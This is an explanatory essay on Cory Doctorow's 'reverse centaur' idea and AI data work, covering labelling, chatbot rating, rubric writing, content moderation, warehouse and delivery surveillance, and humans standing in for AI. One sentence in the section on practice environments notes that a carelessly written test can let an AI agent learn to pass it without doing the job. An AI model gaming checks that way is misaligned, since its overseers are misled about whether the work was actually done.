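# Reverse centaurs and AI data work: who serves the machine, and who captures the value

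## What is a reverse centaur, and what is AI data work?

In writing about automation, a centaur is a person who is assisted by a machine and decides how to use it. A reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine, doing what it cannot do, at a pace and on terms that other people set. Cory Doctorow, a journalist and novelist, popularized the phrase "reverse centaur" and used it in the title of a book published in June 2026. In Paula Lacy's interview *Cory Doctorow* for the magazine Red Pepper, he named a spell checker, a transcription tool and a bicycle as things that make their user a centaur, and described a reverse centaur as "a peripheral to a machine".

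Two chess amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were centaurs in this sense. In June 2005 they won an online tournament that allowed players any help they liked. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and the field included grandmasters about 1,000 points stronger who also had powerful computers. Cramton and Stephen ran four chess programs on three machines and won the final 2.5–1.5. The programs calculated, while the two amateurs decided which positions to explore and which move to play.

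Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP (2025) about a very different partnership with software. Labellers zoom in on photographs of dead people and trace the outline of each wound so that an AI system can learn from the tracings. Kanyugi spoke of whole days spent looking at bodies and crime scenes, with no mental health support. The software cannot find the edge of a wound until people have shown it many examples, and those people have little say over what they look at.

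### From chess teams to "reverse centaur"

The image comes from chess. After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov proposed that humans and computers play on the same side. He called the format "advanced chess" and tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998 against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with a computer for each player. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, excerpted on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), Kasparov explained that his "advantage in calculating tactics had been nullified by the machine," which left planning to the players.

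Freestyle tournaments like the one Cramton and Stephen won went further, allowing teams of any size and any mix of people and programs. Players began to call such a team a centaur. Kasparov concluded from the 2005 result that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working with it. Researchers still repeat this lesson, for instance in *Effective Generative AI* (2024). The word "centaur" has since spread to offices and hospitals. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) applies it to work in which a human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps the final say, as when the head of a hospital uses AI forecasts to allocate beds and staff.

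Chess also shows that a centaur's advantage may not last, because a person can be in charge of a machine and still have less and less to add to it. In 2017 a program playing alone won a major freestyle event, and the best centaur came third. Jon Edwards, a champion of correspondence chess, which permits computer help, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that "everything has changed" since neural-network programs arrived.

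Doctorow reversed the image in a blog post on 17 February 2021, *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*. Its first example was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks that software does badly. Doctorow wrote that customers could use a "cloud" of low-paid pieceworkers as if they were renting computing power, while the software in between hid the fact that people were doing the work. The post also described warehouses where robots set the pace for human pickers, and argued that "the problem here isn't automation, it's power."

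On present evidence, Doctorow coined the phrase "reverse centaur", but the attributions conflict. The publisher of the 2026 book credits Doctorow, in a text that Progressive Geographies (2026) reproduces. Doctorow's own attributions are more modest and have changed. In the 2021 post, Doctorow credits "automation theorists" with the centaur only. The book takes both terms from automation theory, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*. Doctorow describes automation theory as "the academic study of automation" in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found no research that used "reverse centaur" before the 2021 post, though they may have missed some.

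An older version of the idea is "heteromation", a term Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi have used since 2014 for systems that look automatic but draw their value from cheap human work done through computers. *Human augmentation, not replacement* (2022), a management paper, draws a similar contrast based on whether the human or the technology chooses the action, and which of them works out how to carry it out. The machine can empower the worker if the human chooses, but if the technology chooses, the result is what the paper calls human "mechanization". Military writers use "minotaur" for the same thing, a team of humans under the command of an AI.

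Doctorow has defined the reverse centaur in two ways, and a job can meet one definition without meeting the other. *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (2022) emphasizes command. A chess master using a program is the head and the program is the body, whereas an Amazon delivery driver, with cameras tracking eye movements and software setting quotas, is the body of a creature whose head is an AI. The 2026 interview emphasizes filling gaps, with the human doing whatever the machine cannot. Kanyugi plainly fills a gap, but the orders may come from a client and a supervisor rather than from software. A labeller working from home might have fair control over the day and still hold a job that exists only because a machine lacks something. Data work therefore fits the second definition easily, but whether it fits the first depends on who or what directs the worker.

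Neither version determines who gets the money. Doctorow's 2022 essay uses a different word for that, "chickenization", which comes from the American poultry trade. A chicken farmer is nominally an independent business but has a single buyer, which dictates the birds, the feed, the vets and the hours of light in the coop. The farmer learns the price only on delivery, and it is just enough to cover costs and debts. Control and pay often go together, but each needs its own evidence, because a worker could in principle take orders from software all day and earn well, or use software freely and earn very little.

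### Why AI systems need data work

Data work is human work that produces, labels, ranks, checks or filters the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. Developers need it because training requires right answers to compare a model's outputs with. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. To train it, a developer gives it an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a vast number of times.

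People supply that answer for a self-driving car's vision system. A worker outlines each pedestrian and road sign in a street scene, a kind of labelling the industry calls annotation. The model produces its own outlines for the same scene, and training reduces the mismatch between the two. Kanyugi's tracings of wounds serve the same purpose.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do most of their training without labels. In this stage, called pre-training, a model predicts the next word in text that the developer has gathered from the internet, and the text itself contains the answer. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, which a journal accepted in March 2026, notes that human moderators help to clean the data because automatic filters struggle with subtler kinds of harmful material. A model that has only learned to continue text will not reliably do what a user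 asks, so two further stages of training address this.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a wide range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers. Writing is slow, and many requests have no single right answer. Judging which of two answers is better takes less time, so in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to the same prompt and annotators rank them. Since nobody could rank everything a chatbot might write, the developer uses the rankings to train another model, the reward model, to score any answer.

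The scores have a precise meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator will prefer either one is 50 per cent, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent for the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices that annotators made, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Each judgement therefore continues to shape answers the annotator will never see, although the annotator is usually paid only for the minute or two it took.

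AI data work continues after training ends. People check finished models for accuracy and safety, and they check them again when a model moves into a new setting or its performance drifts, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026). The Aapti Institute wrote the report for GIZ, the German government's agency for international cooperation. Developers now also train models on data that other models generate, but the report argues that people still have to validate and correct such data. That is a good reason to expect some human work to remain, though it gives little indication of how much.

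### Developers, intermediaries and workers

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are at the top of the chain. They build models and decide what data they want, but they seldom hire most of their data workers directly. Some keep in-house teams for sensitive tasks, but GIZ finds that the cost of labour near their headquarters keeps these teams small.

Most of the work goes through an intermediary, meaning any firm between the developer and the worker that takes a margin. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, found almost 500 AI data collection and labelling companies in the business database Crunchbase.

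Outsourcing firms, a common kind of intermediary, contract with clients and employ data workers, usually in offices. Examples are Sama in Kenya and Uganda, and CloudFactory in Nepal. The workers share a room with supervisors and colleagues, and most have short contracts. A microtask platform, such as Clickworker or Microworkers, is a website where independent contractors pick up small tasks and are paid by the piece, with no guaranteed income and usually no contact with one another. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, treat outsourcing firms and platforms as routes to much the same pool of people, with Sama and Mechanical Turk as their examples.

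The boundary between the two is not always sharp. Microsoft staff post small tasks on an internal system, but outside vendors recruit the people who do them. In September 2025 Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets its drivers label data through the app that sends them passengers. Under nearly all these arrangements, one company specifies the work and another pays the worker.

### How many people do this work, and where

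Nobody has a reliable count of AI data workers. GIZ and AFP both write of "millions", but neither gives a calculation. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimates that the world has between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, the upper figure being 12.5 per cent of the global labour force, but this includes much more than data work. According to the World Bank's summary, microwork is only one of seven categories, alongside design, consulting, software development, translation, sales support and clerical work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli also notes, in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023), that the estimate includes freelancing as well as microtasks.

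Even for gig work as a whole, the range is wide because the lower and upper estimates use different methods. The lower estimate is based on web scraping and website traffic and excludes China. The upper estimate comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people who work fewer than ten hours a week. The World Bank says that no reliable data sources exist. Its total would also not be a strict upper limit on the number of data workers, because some are office employees of outsourcing firms, not gig workers.

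Counts from inside the industry, by contrast, are too low. Deel, a company that handles international hiring and payroll, reported more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025 (Cunningham, 2026, *Teaching AI to think*). An AI trainer is a data worker who writes or judges model answers and tasks, often with professional expertise, though Deel also uses the title for ordinary labellers. The figure appears to cover only Deel's own platform, so it is only a minimum. The best available estimate is still "millions", which gives only an order of magnitude.

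AI data work is hard to define partly because it is unclear whom to include. An Uber driver who labels pictures between fares is a data worker for a few minutes at a time. Williams and Miceli would also include users who train AI without pay when they solve a "not a robot" puzzle or give a chatbot's answer a thumbs up. They also describe workers in Madagascar who watch security footage for a camera system sold as AI. Those workers are a very pure kind of reverse centaur because they stand in for the machine while it runs, whether or not anyone trains a model on their work.

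It is better known where data workers live than how many there are. GIZ places most of them in South Asia, especially India; the Philippines and neighbouring countries; Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa; and Latin America, where economic crisis has pushed many Venezuelans and Argentines on to the platforms. India and the Philippines already had large call-centre industries and many English-speaking graduates. Most data workers are between 20 and 35, and many are well educated. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports that in International Labour Organization surveys in 2022–23, more than half of the data workers in India and up to half of those in Kenya had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

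Rich countries also have data workers, but many seem to do the work on the side. In a survey published by Scale AI, one of the largest intermediaries, 84 per cent of respondents held at least a bachelor's degree, about double the share in the American workforce, and 94 per cent also had other work, studies or caring duties. Scale AI has an interest in showing contented part-timers, so the survey deserves some caution. Still, the contrast with the ILO's findings is large, since data workers in India and Kenya averaged over 40 hours a week. Someone who labels data on the side can turn down badly paid work more easily than someone who relies on it to pay the rent.

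GIZ concludes that the people who produce the data for AI have no share in the ownership or profits of the resulting systems, and that technology firms in rich countries capture the value these workers do not receive. Low pay for workers and wealth for technology firms do not by themselves prove that the wealth comes from the low pay. The money passes through intermediaries with their own costs to developers that also spend heavily on computers and engineers, and some of the benefit may reach customers as cheaper services.

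## How can automation leave a worker serving the machine?

Most of the evidence about who controls a job comes from outside data work. Warehouse pickers, delivery drivers, journalists and doctors also work alongside machines that can reduce their control over their jobs. Automation can set a worker's pace and let an employer watch every movement. It can also leave the worker to take the blame when a machine fails, or erode the skills needed to correct it.

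### Pace in the warehouse

In an older Amazon warehouse, a picker walks between the shelves to collect the goods that customers have ordered. In a robotic warehouse, the picker stands at a workstation while robots bring the shelves. The picker finds the right item, scans it, turns and drops it into a bin, and then starts on the next. Without the walking, the picker spends the whole shift reaching and grasping.

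Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an American newsroom's investigation based on Amazon's internal records, put the target for pickers at about 100 items an hour before the robots and up to 400 with them. That cut the time for each item from about 36 seconds to as little as nine. Workers gave similar figures, between 350 and 450 an hour, for *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which deals with labour. The report describes workstation screens with a timer that restarts at every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and stretching, going to the toilet or waiting for a broken machine all counted against the average. When workers fall behind, automated systems start a disciplinary process that can end in dismissal.

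Reveal also found that, at the most common type of Amazon warehouse, the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was more than 50 per cent higher at sites with robots than at sites without them. An academic study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023), seems at first to contradict this. It linked robots with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

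Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a severe injury. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that Burtch and colleagues call an injury severe if the worker misses work. Reveal also counted injuries that only led to restricted duties. The robots spare workers heavy lifting and long walks, so fewer fall or break a bone. But more get sprains and strains, which Burtch and colleagues attribute at least partly to the faster pace.

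Amazon denies that speed causes injuries. In its reply to the Senate report, it said that between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries became faster, its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28 per cent and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. It also cited a Washington state judge who ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that regulators had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. But the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analysed the figures Amazon files with the government. Its report, *Failure to Deliver* (2025), put the company's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses.

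These figures do not conflict, because a high rate can fall and still be high. They are also weak evidence about robots. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, which need not make pickers work faster. The comparison between Amazon's sites with and without robots is more useful, and it matters more as the robots spread. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reported in October that the company had passed a million robots.

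### Surveillance in the delivery van

Delivery drivers work out of their supervisors' sight, so cameras monitor them instead. In *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, a December 2025 lecture, Doctorow says the eye-tracking cameras in Amazon's vans deduct points when drivers look the wrong way. The cameras also monitor drivers' mouths, because singing is against the rules. Drivers must use nine apps that score behavior such as braking and swerving, according to *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI*, Washington Monthly's 2026 review of Doctorow's book. Most people who drive Amazon's vans are employees of small delivery firms that contract with Amazon, although the review calls them contractors.

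Surveillance of this kind lets companies enforce rules that they otherwise could not. A dispatcher cannot know whether a driver across town glanced at a phone, but video-analysis software can check every minute of every shift at little extra cost. The software can also make mistakes. In 2021 drivers told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the cameras penalised them when another car cut them off or when they looked in a side mirror. Amazon told Motherboard that accidents had fallen by 48 per cent since it began testing the cameras.

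This evidence is thinner than that on warehouses because it is mostly drivers' accounts and the company's own figures. The cameras may well prevent crashes, but the drivers have no say in whether a look in the mirror counts as distraction.

Doctorow likes a similar device, a system that warns him when his car drifts out of its lane. The difference, as Ethics Unwrapped points out, is that he can turn the warning off. The sensors advise a private motorist, but they give a van driver a score that an employer can act on.

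### Blame for the machine's mistakes

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. By taking the blame, that person protects the technology and the company behind it.

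In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, whose job was to catch the software's errors. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash and failed to recognise her as a pedestrian.

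Doctorow expects something similar in hospitals. In the lecture, an AI salesman advises a hospital to dismiss nine-tenths of its radiologists and have the rest oversee the machine's diagnoses. If each radiologist used to read 100 X-rays a day, as in Doctorow's example, and the number of patients stays the same, each one who remains has to sign off 1,000 a day. That allows less than half a minute for each X-ray in an eight-hour shift. The radiologist hardly has time to disagree with the machine, but has still signed the diagnosis if it misses a tumour. Doctorow calls this job an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies. The hospital is imaginary, though, and the lecture gives no example of a real one that has done this.

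In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and other papers carried a summer supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. Its reading list recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had taken the titles from a chatbot without checking them. The writer accepted full responsibility in an interview with the news site 404 Media, and King Features stopped using the writer's work.

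Doctorow uses the reading list as an example of a reverse centaur, but a less clear one than the warehouse picker. King Features said it had a policy against using AI to create content, so it had not told the freelancer to use a chatbot. Someone who chooses to use a tool and uses it carelessly looks more like a centaur who has done a bad job. The freelancer would be a reverse centaur if the assignment was too large for anyone to finish without a chatbot. The case does illustrate Elish's point about blame, because several organisations handled the list before readers saw it, yet most of the blame fell on one freelancer.

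### Loss of skill in the clinic

A person who checks a machine has to know the work well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, but people tend to lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

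Their study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared only examinations that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors did 795 of these in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after, when the centres were using it for some patients and not for others. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

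That is a fall of about a fifth, which is serious if the software caused it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is wide, at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was also observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the result. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when the software was off. Randomised trials have generally found that such software improves detection while it is switched on.

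These doctors were centaurs, because the software helped them and they made the decisions. If the result holds up, someone can use a helpful tool on good terms and still come to depend on it. Dependence is not the same as taking orders, but a dependent doctor would find it harder to refuse if a hospital later changed the terms.

### Older versions of the idea

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". The worker follows the machine's movements and becomes its living appendage. Marx argued that an owner loses money whenever an expensive machine stands idle, and so wants it to run for as many hours, and as fast, as the workers can bear. He did not blame the machinery itself, which could also have shortened the working day, and he criticised workers who smashed it.

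Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, showed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a worker can end up in much the same position without a greedy owner. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. They also ask the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But the operator now gets little practice, and the failures that require a human are likely to be the difficult ones. People also cannot watch a screen for long if almost nothing happens on it; Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. Operators can therefore become worse at supervising a system as it becomes more reliable.

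Doctorow calls this "automation blindness." His example is airport screeners, who are very good at finding water bottles because they find them all day. They often miss the guns and bombs that government testers try to smuggle past them, because real ones almost never turn up.

In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), Ekbia and Nardi also considered who profits. A heteromated system depends on people but treats their contribution as marginal, while the company that runs it collects most of the value. Ekbia and Nardi include low-paid pieceworkers, but also people who may not think of themselves as working, such as video game players and social media users, whose unpaid activity makes a product more valuable. Many of them enjoy it, so heteromation does not require a harsh boss or an exhausting pace. Workers can also face either of these without heteromation.

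### Does control matter more than the tool?

Doctorow's argument in the lecture and the 2026 book is closest to Marx's. *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs, quotes him as saying that what matters is "the power relationships of the people who use the device", not its technical characteristics. In the lecture's example, a hospital could keep all its radiologists and use the same AI to give them a second opinion. They might read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, because they would sometimes go back for another look, but they would find more tumours. Similarly, Doctorow says in the lecture that experienced programmers who decide for themselves when to use AI often love it, while a programmer whose employer has dismissed half the team may spend the day reviewing the machine's code.

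Doctorow thinks that investors push employers towards the worse arrangement. A second opinion makes radiology better but also more expensive. In his view, AI companies are really selling employers the chance to dismiss a worker and split the salary evenly with the AI company. In Lacy's interview, he said more generally that automation tends to improve quality when workers lead it and to increase quantity when capital does.

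Amazon's pandemic policies provide a rough test of whether work rules affect safety separately from the machines. The company temporarily stopped disciplining warehouse workers for being slow and gave them more time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee, an internal team called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent, but senior leaders refused because they were worried about productivity and late deliveries. If the team was right, Amazon made the work safer by changing the rules without changing the equipment. Amazon says its economists found the team's methods flawed.

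Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitive movements a picker can make before the risk of lower-back injury rises. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* gives the figure as 1,940 in a ten-hour shift. If each pick counts as one movement, someone who picks 350 items an hour passes that limit after about five and a half hours. A picker on foot, at 100 an hour, would not reach it in a ten-hour shift. Amazon did not impose the limit, and says the forced breaks it tried instead were ineffective.

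Together, the two projects suggest that Doctorow is mostly right but goes too far. Managers chose the targets and could have chosen lower ones. But no manager could have demanded 400 items an hour from people who had to walk to each shelf, so the robots greatly raised the targets Amazon could set. The Polish doctors also complicate his argument, because their skills may have declined even though nobody had taken control away from them. Another reservation, raised in the ICWA review, is that the book concentrates on the United States. Doctorow presents the reverse centaur as a general result of how companies use AI, and that claim needs evidence from other labour markets.

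### Objections, and what is left if AI can do the job

Some people like these jobs. The warehouse researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, and George Mason University quotes descriptions of work alongside the robots as "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (an older fulfilment centre). Other workers complained of burnout. Cecilia Hoyos told Reveal she loved her job at Amazon, though it had left her in constant pain.

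People who post online are not a random sample, but it is believable that many pickers would choose to work with the robots again. That counts against Doctorow's remark that "it's horrible to be a reverse centaur". It counts less against the concept, because choosing a job is different from choosing how to do it. A picker who prefers the robotic warehouse still has to keep up with its target.

One could also object that nobody really serves a machine, because a robot has no interests to serve and the picker works for Amazon, which owns the robots. Doctorow would surely agree, since his argument is about bosses. Taken literally, the phrase "serving the machine" could help an employer by making a management decision look like a technical necessity.

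Still, working under software differs from working under a foreman, who cannot time every movement of a hundred people and may let a tired worker ease off for an hour. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving. But if everyone hurries for fear of falling behind, the target can rise with their effort. The machine makes such a system practical by measuring work continuously, though the employer decides how to use those measurements.

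Doctorow's weakest claim is that "chatbots just can't do workers' jobs," a line from the book quoted in Washington Monthly. By late 2026, this is out of date in many fields. In programming, one of the lecture's main examples, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers and often finishes tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler (2025) praised the image of the reverse centaur but regarded it as a stage on the way to full automation. On this view, delivery workers first drive a van, then accompany one that mostly drives itself, and finally lose their jobs.

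Much of Doctorow's idea applies even if AI is good at the work. A machine can set the pace wherever one step still needs a person, however well it does the others. Surveillance becomes more thorough as software gets better at interpreting video. Blame can still fall on a human supervisor as long as the law requires a human signature or a customer wants one. By Bainbridge's reasoning, that supervisor will find rare errors harder to catch than frequent ones. Workers' skills may also fade faster when the machine is good, although this matters less if it is always available and does the work better than they would.

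Doctorow's forecast and political strategy depend much more on the premise that AI cannot do the jobs it is given. He predicts that companies will replace productive workers with it anyway, and will be unable to rehire most of them once the investment bubble bursts. He also urges workers to win over the public by stressing that AI will give customers worse products at higher prices. But if software reads scans more accurately than radiologists do, patients have good reason to side with the hospital. Radiologists would then have to rely on their bargaining strength or on an appeal to fairness. People who fill a gap in a machine also cannot count on being needed for long, since their jobs may disappear when engineers close it.

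## What do people who train AI do, and who or what directs them?

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, describe three roles for data workers. Before an AI system runs, workers can prepare it by making or labelling the data from which its model learns. While it is running, they can impersonate it by doing a job that customers believe software is doing. After it has produced an output, they can verify that output.

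The division comes from research on French microtask workers in 2017 and 2018, and the roles overlap more now. A correction to one model's output often becomes training data for the next. Tubaro and colleagues thought reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, suited only narrow fields such as games. Developers now use it to train models for many kinds of office work, which has created jobs that hardly existed in 2018.

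### Labelling images and video

One task on a French platform was to draw a circle around each tomato in photographs of salads. A teacher who did it in her spare time thought it silly but guessed it was for a nutrition app. An unemployed 25-year-old could make no sense of it and told the researchers, "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope." Other workers marked out dirt tracks in photographs and disagreed about whether they were helping to build a video game or to count racetracks.

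To annotate a picture, the worker chooses a label from the client's list and marks the object. The quickest mark is a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. A polygon follows the object's outline. In semantic segmentation, the worker assigns every pixel to some part of the scene. Tubaro and colleagues put the price at less than ten cents for a box and a few dollars for a fully segmented image. In video, the worker has to keep the marks on the object as it moves from frame to frame.

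Software already does some of this work. A tool may draw a rough outline for the worker to adjust, or a model may label the items for which its confidence is high and pass the rest to people. In the second case, the model's uncertainty determines what the worker sees next. As the model improves, the worker gets fewer easy pictures, much as Bainbridge's control-room operators were left with the tasks that designers could not automate.

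### Rating and rewriting chatbot answers

Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's answers. An instruction guide describes an excellent answer as helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

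The dashboard hides usernames, and OpenAI filters personal information out of the conversations, but it acknowledges that some gets through. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

On other projects, people write as well as judge. In November 2026 the science writer John Horgan received a recruiting email from Mercor, an intermediary that supplies experts to AI developers. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes the email's description of the work, which included writing prompts and reference answers and grading a model's output. In a common variant, workers rewrite a model's best answer until it meets the client's guide.

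These workers verify one model while preparing the next. The job is older than chatbots. A transcriber whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed spent six months checking the French version of a voice assistant. She listened to clips of 3 to 15 seconds, corrected the software's transcript, and tagged background noise that might explain a mistake. Transcribers in other European countries did the same job under the same guidelines.

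### Writing rubrics and practice environments

Training on people's ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were often unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement this way, so AI developers have paid professionals to write a check, called a rubric.

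A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with points attached. For a memo about a contract, a lawyer might award five points for finding the right deadline, three for citing the clause that sets it and two for plain language. A memo that fails only to cite the clause would score 7 out of 10. During training, another model usually marks the answers, and the score serves as the reward. That model can therefore use one lawyer's rubric to mark thousands of attempts that the lawyer never reads.

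A former journalist who uses the name Katya did AI training work for Mercor. Josh Dzieza tells her story in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网 published it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya wrote a question that someone might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

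A practice environment applies the same idea to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An accountant might fill a mock company's files with invoices, ask the agent to find a duplicate payment, and write a test to check that it did. If the test is careless, the agent can learn to pass it without doing the job. The accountant therefore has to think of shortcuts the agent might take, which requires more judgement than drawing a box around a tomato.

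The people who train AI include doctors, lawyers and social workers on part-time contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

### Filtering violent and sexual material

*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker, spent eight hours a day annotating what happened in each frame of pornographic videos. Labels like these can train a filter to recognise such material. Social media content moderators do something similar when they decide whether a post breaks the rules. Their decisions determine whether posts are removed, and can also be used to train automatic filters.

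Some moderators have to complete a task every 50 seconds, according to *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*. Over eight hours without a break, that would be 576 tasks. Doing many of them well requires understanding jokes, slang and local politics, and 50 seconds leaves little time to look anything up.

Developers also want to know how a chatbot will respond to dangerous requests. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that workers said in US lawsuits against Scale AI that they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder. Scale AI would not discuss the cases, but it told AFP that it always warns workers about such topics and that they can stop a task at any time.

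### Standing in for the machine

Nate, a shopping app, promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Nate's founder, who had raised more than $40 million from investors (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that the software completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases on its own, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made purchases by hand. The founder is presumed innocent.

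People sometimes impersonate AI for reasons other than fraud. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every customer's email themselves for eight months to learn what the software would need to do. Once they had built the software, it drafted the replies and human operators approved them, correcting about one in five. In 2019, Google used people for up to a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its service that phones restaurants to book tables.

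Working for an honest back-up service may feel much the same as working for a fraudulent one, because in both cases the customer expects the speed of a computer and does not know that a person is involved. Some start-ups use people because that is cheaper than building the AI they advertise, so this kind of work can last longer than companies' descriptions of their technology suggest.

### A shift, from typing test to payment

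After his day of annotating videos, Asia had a second job as a chat operator. Applicants had to accept a confidentiality agreement before they could continue, and had to show that they could type at least 40 words a minute (Asia, 2025, *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*).

At the start of a shift, Asia logged in to a dashboard with three to five invented profiles, such as a college student in California or a nurse. The platform then assigned him customers who wanted romantic or sexual conversation. Other operators might have been running a chat for days, so he had to read back through it to learn which character he was playing and what they had already told the customer. He then replied in character, trying to hide the change of operator, while keeping several other conversations going.

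The dashboard showed a running count of his messages. The company also tracked how fast he replied and whether customers stayed engaged. He could not refuse or skip a conversation. The platform sometimes checked that he was not a bot. Once, he was so deep in a role that he insisted he was a real woman, when he only had to prove he was human. He earned five cents for each message that reached the required length. Operators who fell behind could get warnings, receive fewer assignments, or lose the job.

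Koebler writes that Asia's "boss was an algorithm". The software assigned and counted his work, but the company had decided what to count. It is less certain that this was AI data work. Some customers seemed to suspect they were talking to a bot, and Asia came to believe he was training an AI companion or even pretending to be one, but the company never confirmed either. His account is good evidence of what it is like to work under such a system, but weaker evidence of the system's purpose.

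### How software manages data workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, score, pay and dismiss workers. Microtask platforms depend on it because they have few supervisors and many workers who never meet them. Mechanical Turk has published its rules in some detail. The platform closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing users can still use it.

When a worker on Mechanical Turk accepts a task, a timer starts. The client, whom Amazon calls a requester, decides how long it runs. If time runs out, the task becomes available to other workers. After a worker submits an answer, the requester has up to 30 days to approve it, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. New workers can't withdraw money until at least ten days after their first task. Statistical models identify the top workers, who get access to extra tasks. Workers can't apply for this status,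 and they can lose it if their results decline.

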